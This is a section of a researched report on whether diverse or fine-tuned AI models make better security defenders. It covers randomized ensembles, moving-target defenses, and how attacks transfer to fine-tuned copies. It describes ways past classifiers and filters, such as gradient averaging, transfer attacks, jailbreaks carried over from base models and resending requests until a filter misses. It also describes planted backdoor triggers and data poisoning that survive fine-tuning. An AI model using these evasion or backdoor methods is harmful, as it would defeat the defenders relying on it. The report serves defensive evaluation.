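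For example, suppose an attacker can fool each classifier on 60% of inputs, and *s* is 20%. A coin flip lowers the attacker's success rate from 60% to 50%. If *s* were 60%, the highest value possible here, the rate would fall to 30%. Flipping a coin between two classifiers can never lower the attacker's success rate below half the rate against the weaker one, so adding a weak classifier for variety is usually a mistake. If an attacker can fool one on 40% of inputs and the other on 90%, the site should use only the first, because a coin flip would leave the rate at 45% or higher.

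In practice *s* tends to be small, because attacks transfer between models. Dbouk and Shanbhag propose a training method designed for random mixes, and report that it matches the robustness of adversarial training and of a leading conventional ensemble with a fraction of the computation. A random mix may therefore be worth using because it needs less computation, even if it is not much harder to beat.

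### Why noise stopped fewer attacks than it seemed to

Other defenses keep one model but randomize what it does, for example by randomly cropping or resizing each photo before classifying it. These defenses looked very effective in early tests. Attackers usually improve an altered photo step by step, using the model's gradient as a guide, and the randomness changes that gradient each time they compute it.

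But the noise hides the model's weaknesses without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients hard to use, through randomness or other means. Against the random defenses, researchers could average the gradient over many random draws to recover a useful direction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reports that this averaging reduces the accuracy of a network protected by random transformations to 0%.

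According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a random defense now have to check that it does not succeed by hiding gradients. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that even this check can mislead, because the attack on Pinot's mix did average over the random choice.

### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

Some random defenses have a mathematical guarantee. The best known is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. The classifier can decline to answer if no answer wins clearly enough. An attacker's small change affects few of the votes because the noise is much larger.

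Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, where *p* is above one half. Then no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 90%, the limit is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 photo, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, that allows a change of just over 1% to every value.

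The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and it applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. The defender also has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance of error. The guarantee is of little use against malware, because an attacker can change most of a program without making it less harmful.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether smoothing protects a model because its noise is unpredictable. They used the same noise for every input instead of drawing new noise each time. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker knows this noise, but with five or more noisy copies of each input, smoothing resisted attacks about as well as before. The protection came from the vote over these copies and depended little on whether the attacker could predict the noise.

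The same was true of a second defense, which adds noise to a photo and then uses a model to clean it up. A third, similar defense was weaker when it reused the same noise instead of generating new noise each time, with accuracy under attack falling from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns worked as well as unlimited randomness.

Adding new noise to each query also helps attackers who keep trying. If a classifier labels an altered photo correctly with probability *p* each time, it does so *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. At 99% per try, an attacker who sends the same photo 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. A classifier with fixed noise gives the same answer every time. For this reason, and because randomness makes a defense's weaknesses harder for testers to find, Lucas and colleagues advise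 defenders to avoid randomness where they can. They acknowledge that it helps against some attackers who can see only the model's answers.

This is good advice for one site, but if every site used the same fixed noise, they would all have the same weak points. Each site could instead fix its own noise and keep it secret, as ASLR does with addresses. Lucas and colleagues left the value of that secrecy to future work. It probably helps little with smoothing, because if different noise barely changes the answers, sites with different noise will mostly be vulnerable to the same attacks.

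### Systems that keep changing their models

Moving-target defenses for machine learning change the models themselves. In *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) distinguish "naive" systems, which switch between models in a fixed set, from "full" systems, which regularly replace the set with new models. In 122 papers of interest, they found only four full systems.

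| System | Task | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratDef (2022) | Detecting Android and Windows malware | The model that answers, from a fixed set | Each request |
| HybridMTD (2025) | Classifying images, tweets, tables and heart signals | The group of models that votes | Each request |
| Morphence (2021) | Classifying images | All the models | After a set number of requests |
| DeepMTD (2022) | Recognising road signs | All the models | When the car has computing time to spare, such as while charging |
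| Sardino (2023) | Recognising road signs | All the models | Each video frame |
| MTDroid (2024) | Detecting Android malware | All the models | After a series of requests or too many failures |

Morphence makes new models by copying a trained one, adding random noise to each copy's weights, and retraining each copy on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation. Some copies also get adversarial training. Every model classifies each image, and Morphence returns the prediction made with the highest confidence.

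DeepMTD takes about 45 minutes to make 20 replacement models. Its designers later built Sardino, which uses another network to generate the weights directly in milliseconds. Checking the accuracy of 100 new models would take 7.2 seconds, so Sardino uses them unchecked. Individual models recognised between 94.6% and 96.9% of signs, and a vote among 100 models was slightly more accurate than the best single model.

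The designers mostly report good results. Morphence resisted attacks better than a single model and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, though the most transferable attacks still often worked across its models. Rashid and Such (2022) report that StratDef can raise accuracy by more than 50% in the worst conditions. Tahayori, Saad and colleagues (2025) tested HybridMTD against seven kinds of attack and found that it consistently beat single models and older moving-target designs.

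### What further testing found

In *Toward Effective Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial AI*, Martin, Fan and colleagues (2021) trained several models, altered inputs at random, and randomized the final decision. This combination did not stop an attacker with full knowledge, who could prepare attacks on a copy of the system without the random final step. The models were also too alike. The team concluded that the defense's success against attackers without inside knowledge depends crucially on attacks not transferring between the models.

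Rashid and Such found similar results in a broader test of malware detectors, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They attacked StratDef, Morphence, DeepMTD and MTDeep, an older system that uses game theory to choose a model. The attackers did not know that they faced a moving target and could see only its verdicts. They either prepared files using their own models or adjusted each file by trial and error on the real system.

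| Share of altered files that got through | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared on other models, average | 56% | 50% | 13% |
| Prepared on other models, highest | 96% | 96% | 42% |
| Trial and error, average | 72% | 90% | 69% |
| Trial and error, highest | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The trial-and-error averages include three static defenses. The Windows figures are lower partly because attackers in that test could add features to files but not remove any. The researchers also altered lists of program features, which is easier than altering working programs, as a real attack would require.

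Two of the four systems hardly changed models. MTDeep's calculations always selected the same one, and DeepMTD replaces its models only when it is idle. Morphence replaced its models after about 1,000 requests, but trial-and-error attacks usually needed fewer than 150, so most succeeded before the change. As with the programs that Evans's team analysed, a change helps only if it comes after the attacker learns the secret and before they use it.

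StratDef did best in several tests run by the two researchers who designed it. On the AndroZoo dataset, fewer than 1% of the files prepared on other models got past it, but trial and error worked much better. Once a file had got past StratDef, it did so again in 53% to 95% of further attempts, depending on the dataset, compared with 100% for the other systems. Even at 53%, an attacker who can make three attempts gets through at least once about 90% of the time.

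A simple ensemble that acted on an alarm from any one model was also hard to evade, but it raised far more false alarms. Systems with more models were not reliably more robust, but those that mixed different kinds of model, such as decision trees and neural networks, did better than those with only neural networks. Rashid and Such recommend checking that a system changes in use and combining it with a way to detect attacks in progress.

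#### Would replacing the models help more?

Ryan and colleagues consider naive systems too weak, because a patient attacker can eventually learn about every model in a fixed set. They also found that StratDef can be less random than it appears. In one setting for strong attackers, it uses one model 98.55% of the time and a single alternative the rest of the time. That choice has about 0.11 bits of entropy, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip.

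They also criticise the malware tests, which may be too harsh on full systems. Rashid and Such tested DeepMTD but not its much faster successor, Sardino. It is also unclear how often they replaced DeepMTD's models, if at all.

Still, new models help only if they have new weaknesses. Morphence makes each set from the same data in the same way, so an attack that transfers well may also work on the next set. Ryan and colleagues warn that frequent replacement also creates an opening, because an attacker could flood a system with requests so that it has no time to make new models. They also ask how MTDroid could detect that it had failed too often, since a detector gets no signal when it misses malware.

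Replacing models can also help protect small connected devices such as cameras and sensors. An attacker can buy one of these devices, take it apart and study its malware detector. If each device runs a different model, an attack that defeats one detector does not necessarily defeat the others. This is the same defense as secretly choosing a model for each site, and its value depends on how well attacks transfer between the devices' models.

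### Random prompts and settings for language models

A company that uses a language model as a defender can vary the wording of the model's instructions, the temperature, or which model it uses. This easily produces many combinations. For example, ten sentences with four possible wordings each give 4^10, or about a million, prompts, which is 20 bits of entropy.

Choosing among a million prompts gives more randomness than the 16 bits PaX gave shared libraries, but the comparison is misleading because an attacker who needs a memory address has to get it exactly right. An attack on a language model may work under most wordings of the prompt, and the attacker then doesn't need to know which one the site uses. If an attack works with 90% of the million prompts, it has a 90% chance of working on the first try. A defender should therefore measure the share of settings under which the same attack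 works, instead of counting the settings.

Evidence suggests this share may often be high. In the programming experiments by Nogueira's team, changing the style of the prompt barely reduced shared failures, though nobody was attacking the models. Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. Their majority vote over altered copies of a prompt, which resembles randomized smoothing, lowered the attackers' success only from 74% to 65%, and some of that difference could be due to chance.

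Running the filter at a high temperature helps attackers in the same way as fresh noise, because they can resend a harmful request until the filter misses it. At the lowest temperature, the filter gives nearly the same answer every time, so resending the request gains them little.

When a company searches its own code for flaws, repeated runs favour the defender, so the company might vary the settings of its flaw finder but keep its filter's settings fixed.

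## Do locally fine-tuned copies have different blind spots?

Locally fine-tuned copies tend to keep their base model's blind spots, and are likely to keep more of them when a site retrains less of the model. Researchers have trained image classifiers whose weaknesses barely overlap, but no more than eight at a time. Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile because a model can learn from local data to detect threats it would otherwise miss.

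### What a site can vary

| What varies | What it changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data, with all weights retrained | Any weight, depending on the site's examples | The starting point, and whatever the examples give no reason to change |
| A small set of added weights | A correction to the base model's calculations | Every weight in the base model |
| Random seed | The order of the training examples and other chance details | The base model and the training data |
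| Secret key | An extra calculation that alters the model's scores | The base model underneath |
| Decision threshold | How suspicious an input must look before the site blocks it | Every score the model gives |

Changing the threshold adds the least variety. Suppose a model scores inputs from 0 to 1, and one site blocks everything above 0.5 while another blocks everything above 0.7. An attack that scores 0.6 gets past only the second site, but one that scores 0.2 gets past both. Any attack that gets past the first site also gets past the second, so their blind spots differ only in size.

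Added weights are the usual choice for large language models, which are expensive to retrain in full. The standard method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small "adapter" alongside it. If one layer of the base has a *d* × *d* grid of weights *W*, the copy uses

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *BA*

where *B* is a *d* × *r* grid, *A* is an *r* × *d* grid, and *s* sets the strength of the addition. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the site trains 65,536 numbers for that layer instead of 16.8 million.

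Many users download an adapter instead of training their own. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, including some for security classification, and users often add one to a base model after only a quick check. Two companies that add the same adapter to the same base model end up with identical models.

### How much a copy inherits

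The clearest measurements come from image classifiers. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) attacked fine-tuned copies using only the public base models, without access to the copies' weights or training data.

These networks process an image in layers, and a site can freeze the early layers and retrain the rest. The later layers receive only the output of the early ones. If the last frozen layer produces the same output for a photo of one person as for a photo of another, retraining the layers after it can't correct the mistake.

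| Task | Layers retrained | Attack got the wrong answer it aimed for | Attack got any wrong answer | Copy's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last of 16 | 92.6% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Irises | Last of 16 | 95.9% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Flowers | All 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% | 95.6% |

The tasks used different images and allowed different amounts of alteration, so retraining may not explain all of the gap. The 100% result for irises is also weak evidence of inheritance, because that model misread images after almost any small disturbance.

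A comparison within the face task is more convincing. Attacks that imitated the target at layer 13 or later succeeded at least 88.4% of the time, but only 1.2% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which are harder to imitate with small changes. A copy retrained from layer 11 onwards would probably have resisted this attack much better.

Wang's team also tried a conventional attack on the base model's final answers. Fewer than 0.3% of the altered images fooled the copies, whose final layers had different labels. A vendor that ran only this test could wrongly conclude that the copies had inherited almost none of the base model's blind spots.

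Keeping the choice of base model secret may not help much either. When a copy had only its last layer retrained, a few queries were enough to identify which of seven public models it came from. The technique did not work on the traffic-sign and flower models, which had more layers retrained.

But retraining more layers needs more data. With 90 photos of each person, retraining the whole face model cut its accuracy from 98.6% to 75.9%. With 50 photos of each, retraining the last three layers gave 19.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the last layer alone. A company with few confirmed attacks to train on might also have to choose between an accurate copy and one with different blind spots.

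Fine-tuned language models also inherit weaknesses from their base models. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, made five fine-tuned copies of each of eight public models and tested attacks on their safety training. Attacks developed on a copy's own base model worked better against the copy than attacks developed on an unrelated model. Averaged over the eight models, an existing attack succeeded 50% of the time with full access to the copy and 22% of the time with access only to the base. A new attack designed to transfer succeeded 76% of the time without access to the copy. Fine-tuning therefore gave some protection against the existing attack but little against the one designed to transfer.

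These were small models, fine-tuned on general instructions, programming and mathematics. A copy trained to recognise intrusions might change more, or in ways that matter more to an attacker.

### Planted triggers

Some blind spots are deliberate. Someone who can tamper with a model's training may plant a trigger, such as a rare word, that makes the model give a chosen answer. A malware detector tampered with in this way could label any file containing the trigger as safe. If the trigger is in a popular base model, it may survive in thousands of locally fine-tuned copies.

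Fine-tuning can disable simple backdoor triggers. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), further training on clean data reduced the success rate of such triggers to 0% in one small language model and below 5% in another. But Ghanem cites a preprint by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model trained to write exploitable bugs in response to a trigger kept doing so after later safety training.

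The method of fine-tuning also matters. Retraining every weight can partly overwrite a trigger, but LoRA often leaves it working. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analyse this with a simplified model that has one layer. They calculate that the adapter overrides the trigger if its strength *s* is greater than

(ρ_trigger / ρ_adapter) × (σ_base / σ_adapter)

σ is the most that a set of weights can amplify an input. ρ_trigger measures how hard the trigger pushes towards the wrong answer, and ρ_adapter measures how hard the adapter pushes back when the trigger is present, each as a share of the maximum possible. If ρ_trigger is twice ρ_adapter and the base weights can amplify an input 20 times as much as the adapter's weights, *s* has to exceed 40. The result holds if ρ_trigger is the trigger's full strength, but the published assumption sets only a minimum for it.

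In the two families of older language models that Luong and Chen measured, the adapters amplified inputs far less than the base weights did. One reason is that the base models were already good at the new task. For example, a model trained on film reviews classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before fine-tuning, so an adapter had little left to change. Similarly, the better a base security model already does a site's job, the less fine-tuning may change it.

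Luong and Chen also propose a modified form of LoRA that makes the adapter rely less on the base model, and they report that this change makes triggers much less effective.

Attackers can also poison local training data. The 2025 paper *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* tested three kinds of planted trigger in copies of a three-billion-weight language model. When 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the triggers worked 85% to 89% of the time in LoRA copies. Ghanem also cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which a handful of crafted files steered a code-writing model towards insecure suggestions, and could target a single project. Poisoned data that only one site uses affects only that site, but if several companies fine-tune on the same public threat reports, their models could all learn the same trigger.

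### Copies trained to fail on different inputs

A vendor can train models to differ rather than rely on fine-tuning to produce variety. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, trained sets of "adversarially disjoint" image classifiers, intended for release to different users. As with DVERGE, the aim was to stop attacks from transferring between networks, but each user would run only one of them.

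Training starts with the usual penalty for wrong answers. For every pair of copies *i* and *j*, it adds

max(loss of *i* on an image altered to fool *j* − loss of *i* on the original image, 0)

The loss measures how wrong a copy's answer is, so training penalises a copy whenever an attack on another copy makes its own answers worse (the transfer penalty). Training also penalises copies whose gradients point the same way, but this gradient penalty did little on its own. Against a standard attack prepared on another copy, three copies trained with only the gradient penalty were right 21% of the time, compared with 86% with only the transfer penalty and 96% with both.

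The next table compares these copies with three networks that had ordinary adversarial training and different random seeds. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Set | No attack | Standard attack from another copy | Attack built to transfer, from another copy | Standard attack, averaged over all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adversarially trained | 85.2% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 54.5% |
| 3 disjoint | 94.1% | 95.8% | 89.5% | 63.9% |
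| 5 disjoint | 93.7% | 93.8% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| 8 disjoint | 93.5% | 89.9% | 79.1% | 78.7% |

The last column includes the copy that the attacker used. A standard attack on that copy nearly always succeeds if the set is disjoint, but only a little over half the time if the set is adversarially trained. With eight disjoint copies, a standard attack fools about 21% of sites on average. Some copies did better on attacked photos than on ordinary ones, probably because they had been trained to handle each other's attacks.

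Keeping transfer low was harder in larger sets of copies. With eight copies, transfer rates for the attack built to transfer also varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of almost 19 percentage points. Even if the average rate is low, attacks could therefore transfer much more often between some pairs of sites.

A vendor also can't easily add another copy for a new customer. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained a fifth copy without changing the first four, accuracy under a standard attack crafted using another copy was 88.7%, compared with 95.1% when they trained all five together. They left open how to produce a large population of disjoint copies or add to one without starting again.

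### Copies with a secret key

A secret key can produce many more variants. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) considered a vendor whose customers might attack one another. Each customer can query their own copy around a million times but can't see its weights, and gets only a few attempts to attack the victim's copy.

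The vendor trains one image classifier, then modifies each copy using a different secret number. One method adds a calculation that creates artificial weak points, or decoys, in different places in each copy. An attacker who searches for a small change to an image that fools their own copy usually finds a decoy, which the victim's copy doesn't have. Another method ties each possible answer to another chosen at random, so that lowering the score for one also lowers the score for the other.

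Zhang's team ran three attacks on one copy and measured how many of the successful images also fooled a second copy.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10 photos | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately with different seeds | 5.5–27% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Paired answers, same trained model | 20.5–34% | 7.9–19.8% |
| Decoys, same trained model | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Decoys and separate training | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

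The decoys reduced accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 94.5% on photos and from 95.8% to 95.3% on traffic signs. Each copy needed only 2 kilobytes of extra storage and no retraining, whereas training another copy took more than an hour.

However, decoys leave the base model's own weak points in place. An attacker who finds one may be able to exploit it on every copy. Abdelnabi and Fritz point to an earlier defense that also lured attackers towards planted weak points, and attackers partly got around it without knowing where those points were. Zhang's attacks were not designed to avoid the decoys.

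The low transfer between separately trained copies may also depend on the attack. Abdelnabi and Fritz's three adversarially trained networks kept 74% accuracy against an attack that made only the smallest change needed to fool one of them. When the same attack was set to produce a confident wrong answer, accuracy fell to 8%.

Pairing answers doesn't suit many security tools, because they have too few possible answers. Ten answers allow 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign partners. A filter that can only allow or block has two, and neither changes its decisions, since adding 80% of each score to the other leaves the higher score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy answers when there are too few, but they did not test this.

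### Attackers who pool copies

An attacker can buy several copies under different names. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's set of four, the fourth copy still correctly classified 96.9% of photos altered to fool the other three. When the attacker had all four, every copy's accuracy fell to almost zero, so one altered photo could usually fool the whole set.

If a vendor gives each customer one of eight copies at random, an attacker needs only about 22 purchases on average to collect all eight. With ten purchases, the attacker has a 74% chance of getting the copy that a particular victim uses.

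An attacker can't collect every keyed copy, but can look for what the copies have in common. Zhang's team attacked the average of several copies' answers, in which the effects of the different keys partly cancel out. As the attacker added copies to the average, the attack gradually became more successful against a new copy. Keyed copies still resisted it better than copies that differed only in their training seeds. The team designed this attack itself and describes the test as preliminary, so a more determined attacker might do better.

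### Compared with individually compiled programs

A diversifying compiler moves the addresses and code fragments that an attack needs, while each build does the same job by construction. Fine-tuning can do the opposite, changing a model's answers to harmless inputs while leaving in place the weakness that an attack uses.

A software vendor can also count how many code fragments stay in the same place from one build to the next. A fine-tuned model has no comparable parts to count. An attack may still work after either a small or a large change to the model's weights, so the vendor has to test the attack on the copies.

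Keeping a fine-tuned copy secret also protects it less than keeping an individual software build secret. An attacker who has never seen a victim's build usually can't predict its layout without a leak. Wang's and Tan's attackers never had the fine-tuned copies either, but they learned enough from the public base model to attack them.

### The separate value of local data

Fine-tuning a model on one company's data can make it a better defender without giving it different blind spots from other companies' copies. Suppose a model misses 10% of common attacks and 30% of attacks specific to one company's systems, and the specific attacks make up a fifth of the total. Its overall miss rate is 14%. If fine-tuning cuts the miss rate for the specific attacks to 10%, the overall rate falls to 10%. But the copy may miss exactly the same common attacks as every other company's copy, and a criminal can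 reuse those attacks against all of those companies.

In Wang's results, retraining more layers on local data greatly improved accuracy when the new task differed from the base model's. On flowers, retraining only the last layer gave 43.6% accuracy, and retraining everything gave 95.6%. On traffic signs, retraining the last six layers instead of one raised accuracy from 62.5% to 96.2%. In both cases, the more accurate copy also differed more from its base. With faces, a task close to the base model's, the most accurate copy was the one that changed least and so inherited the most from its base.

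Security work may contain both kinds of task. A company's unusual industrial network could justify extensive retraining, while its email probably looks much like other companies' email. Palo Alto Networks got fewer false findings after it trained a model on its own environment, but that doesn't show whether the model missed different attacks than before.

A copy may also learn to treat an intruder's activity as harmless if the intruder is already active when the company collects its examples of normal traffic.

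None of the experiments by Wang, Tan, Abdelnabi and Fritz, or Zhang tested a deployed security product. To measure both benefits, a vendor could test the original model and several customers' copies on the same set of common attacks, then test each copy on attacks from its own site. If the copies missed fewer of their own sites' attacks than the original model did, that would show the value of local data. Fine-tuning would be shown to have added variety if the copies missed fewer of the common attacks together than expected for models with a shared base and the same individual miss rates.

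## What does diversity cost in accuracy, computing and maintenance?

For most sites, the largest burden of diversity is probably staff time. A second AI model often adds little to the computing bill, but people have to check its false alarms, retest it after every update and secure the connection to another supplier. A site that replaces its best model with a weaker one for variety also misses more attacks.

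### Replacing the best model or adding to it

If the best model misses 5% of attacks and the alternatives miss 15%, a site that switches to an alternative misses 150 attacks in 1,000 instead of 50. A site that keeps the best model, adds a second and acts on an alarm from either misses no more attacks than before. How many fewer it misses depends on the correlation *r* between the two models' misses.

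| Correlation *r* | Attacks missed per 1,000, best model plus one that misses 15% | Attacks missed per 1,000, best model plus another that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 17 |
| 0.6 | Impossible | 31 |

In the first pair, *r* can't exceed about 0.55. At that value, the weaker model misses everything the best one misses, so adding it gains nothing.

A strong second model with a correlation of 0.6 can do as well as a weak one with a correlation of 0.3. So before paying for a product because its blind spots are unusual, a buyer should check how many attacks it misses in total.

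The second model also adds false alarms. Suppose a site checks 10,000 events a day, ten of them attacks. The best model flags 1% of harmless events and the weaker one flags 2%. The two models' misses have a correlation of 0.3, as do their false alarms. Adding the weaker model raises the number of false alarms from about 100 a day to 256. If each takes ten minutes to check, analysts have 26 more hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than three of them full-time. The site catches one more attack about every five days, so each extra attack caught takes roughly 136 analyst hours.

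Adding a second model may be worth the extra false alarms if a missed attack could close a hospital. But the site should first try making its best model more sensitive, until that model alone raises as many false alarms as the two together, 256 a day. If it then catches as many attacks as the pair, the site doesn't need the second model.

Checking model-written patches by hand is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents in the laboratory on the AI Cyber Challenge's 63 flaws, and paid $120 in model fees for one agent and $222 for the other. Reviewing each agent's patches took one person-week, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed $60 an hour for 40 hours, or about 11 to 20 times the model fees.

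### What the computing costs

The best-known cost figure from the AI Cyber Challenge is $152, which DARPA called the average cost per competition task. DARPA compared it with bug bounties, which can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, describe the figure more narrowly as the cost per success, where a success is a proof of a flaw, a patch, an assessed report or a bundle of related results.

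The $152 figure is probably too low for budgeting. Total spending was $359,000 according to the slides, which would mean about 2,400 successes at $152 each. But Zhang's team published submission counts and accuracy rates that imply only about 430 correct results after removing duplicates, or roughly $830 each. Duplicates may explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse alone submitted over 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

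The next table lists each team's spending. The cost per flaw is total spending, including spending on patches, divided by the number of flaws found.

| Team | Machines | Models | Total per flaw found | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $2,400 | 3.80 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $1,400 | 5.54 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $900 | 6.63 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $2,700 | 2.04 |
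| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $2,100 | 2.35 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $1,000 | 2.64 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1.25 |

Team Atlanta, which ran a large ensemble, spent 2.6 times as much as the runner-up and scored 1.8 times as many points. The spending figures for Trail of Bits and Theori are probably too low for a fair comparison, because their systems stalled partway through and may have stopped incurring costs. Machines accounted for 78% of all spending, so adding a second model to a system that already runs many fuzzers may not raise its total cost much.

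Costs for a single project have since become modest. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Georgia Tech's shared platform to scan eight open-source projects on one machine with three bug-finding components from Team Atlanta's system. Each scan had 24 hours, 16 processor cores and at most $50 for model use. The scans found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed one more when the paper appeared.

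At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, each scan cost at most $69 and each bug about $55. Giving a second model its own $50 budget would therefore be cheap for most companies. But Chin and colleagues warn that a single system with no spending limit can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

A live filter checks every request, so adding a second filter of the same size doubles the filtering computation for as long as the service runs. Users also wait for the slower of the two.

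### A second model or another run?

The same money could instead pay for more runs of the first model. In a hypothetical set of 100 flaws, each run of model A has a 50% chance of finding each of 60 flaws and no chance of finding the other 40. Each run of model B has a 30% chance of finding each of the 60 and a 20% chance of finding each of the 40. This example assumes that all runs are independent and cost the same.

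| Runs of A so far | New flaws expected from another run of A | New flaws expected from a run of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 17 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 10.3 |

After one run of A, running A again or switching to B finds about the same number of new flaws. After three runs of A, switching to B finds almost three times as many new flaws as running A again, although B is much weaker on the flaws that A can find. A company can therefore repeat its best model until new findings become rare, then try a different one, without knowing in advance which flaws both models miss.

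*Baselines Before Architecture* tested general coding agents on 104 tasks in which the agent had to break into a practice target, and found that repeated runs of a plain agent can match or exceed some published specialised systems. Changing how agents running one model divide the work may also provide some variety without adding another supplier. According to PentesterLab (2026), Anthropic set 45 agents to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, and the agents found largely different flaws when they coordinated than when each had its own assigned part of the code.

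Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compared ten combinations of model and agent tool on the competition's 63 flaws. The best combination fixed about 45 correctly and the weakest about 36. The team then had one model choose among several agents' patches for each flaw, and its choices matched or beat the best single agent's patches. Choosing among three worked best on average, while more candidates cost proportionally more and brought no reliable gain.

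However, each combination ran only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether three patches from the best agent would have worked as well. Many agents also made some of the same mistakes. For one Wireshark flaw, many of them wrote patches that relied on a packet length the attacker controls. Choosing among patches can't help if they all contain the same mistake.

Upgrading the agent helped more than adding a second one. In the laboratory tests, adding a second agent to a 2025 version of Claude Code raised the number of correct fixes from 33 to 36, while the best single agent of early 2026 fixed about 45. Time spent maintaining an old second agent might therefore be better used to test and adopt a new first one.

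More agents also create duplicates. *PatchIsland*, the design behind Team Atlanta's patching ensemble, repaired 84 of 92 flaws in its designers' own evaluation, but it needed two steps to remove repeated crashes and patches.

### Testing, auditing and reproducing many versions

Connecting another system takes only days, at least on a shared platform. Chin's team needed about one person-day for each of the two easiest systems it adapted, three for another and over four for the hardest. In the competition, all seven teams had separately built much of the same supporting software, including controls on model spending and test environments for patches. Each team would also have to update its own version whenever a model supplier or cloud company changed its interface.

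The work continues after installation because suppliers keep updating their models. If three suppliers each update a model every two months, the site has 18 updates a year to test, instead of six with one supplier. Versions can change even during a short evaluation, as happened with one of the agent tools in Team Atlanta's experiment.

When a site updates one model in an ensemble, it has to measure that model's own miss rate and how often it misses the same attacks as the other models, because the update may change both. Measuring a joint miss rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,100 test attacks. This takes little computing, because the site can store the other models' answers and rerun only the updated model. Keeping 1,100 attacks relevant and out of the models' training data is harder. With five models there are ten pairs to audit, and each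 model update affects four of them.

Diversity also makes a missed attack harder to investigate. A software vendor can recreate each build from its seed, but a customer can't recreate a model that runs on the supplier's machines. The supplier may have replaced the version that missed the attack, and even the same version may answer differently next time. The customer therefore has to record each model's version, instructions, settings and answer at the time, along with any random choice of model. If it fine-tunes its own copies, it also has to keep the old weights.

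Updates also complicate certification. Standards such as IEEE 1012 require organisational independence, which an auditor can confirm once from contracts and organisation charts, but Ghanem's measure of joint failures would require retesting each affected pair after every significant update.

Staff also need to learn how each model behaves, including which harmless programs it tends to flag. A small security team may catch more attacks with one product it knows well than with three it barely understands.

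### More connections to secure

Each additional supplier means another account, another set of access keys and another company that handles the site's data. Many organisations simplify this with a gateway, a program that sends requests to different suppliers through one interface. Five of the seven AI Cyber Challenge finalists used LiteLLM, a popular gateway.

In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that ran on installation and stole passwords, keys and files. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, which distributes most Python software, the attackers had first exploited Trivy, a security scanner, and obtained an access token.

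The LiteLLM versions containing malware were available for 46 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in that time. Automated systems may account for many of them, so the number of victims is uncertain. Hnyk also found 2,337 other software packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

An organisation that adopts a gateway to use several models can thus create a new monoculture in the gateway itself. The gateway may hold the keys to every supplier, so one theft would expose them all. Fixing the version of each component and giving each key a low spending limit would reduce the damage, but both need maintenance.

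### Keeping a defender when a model disappears

Diversity also means that if one supplier withdraws a model, a site with a model from another supplier can continue working. This benefit doesn't depend on the models catching different attacks.

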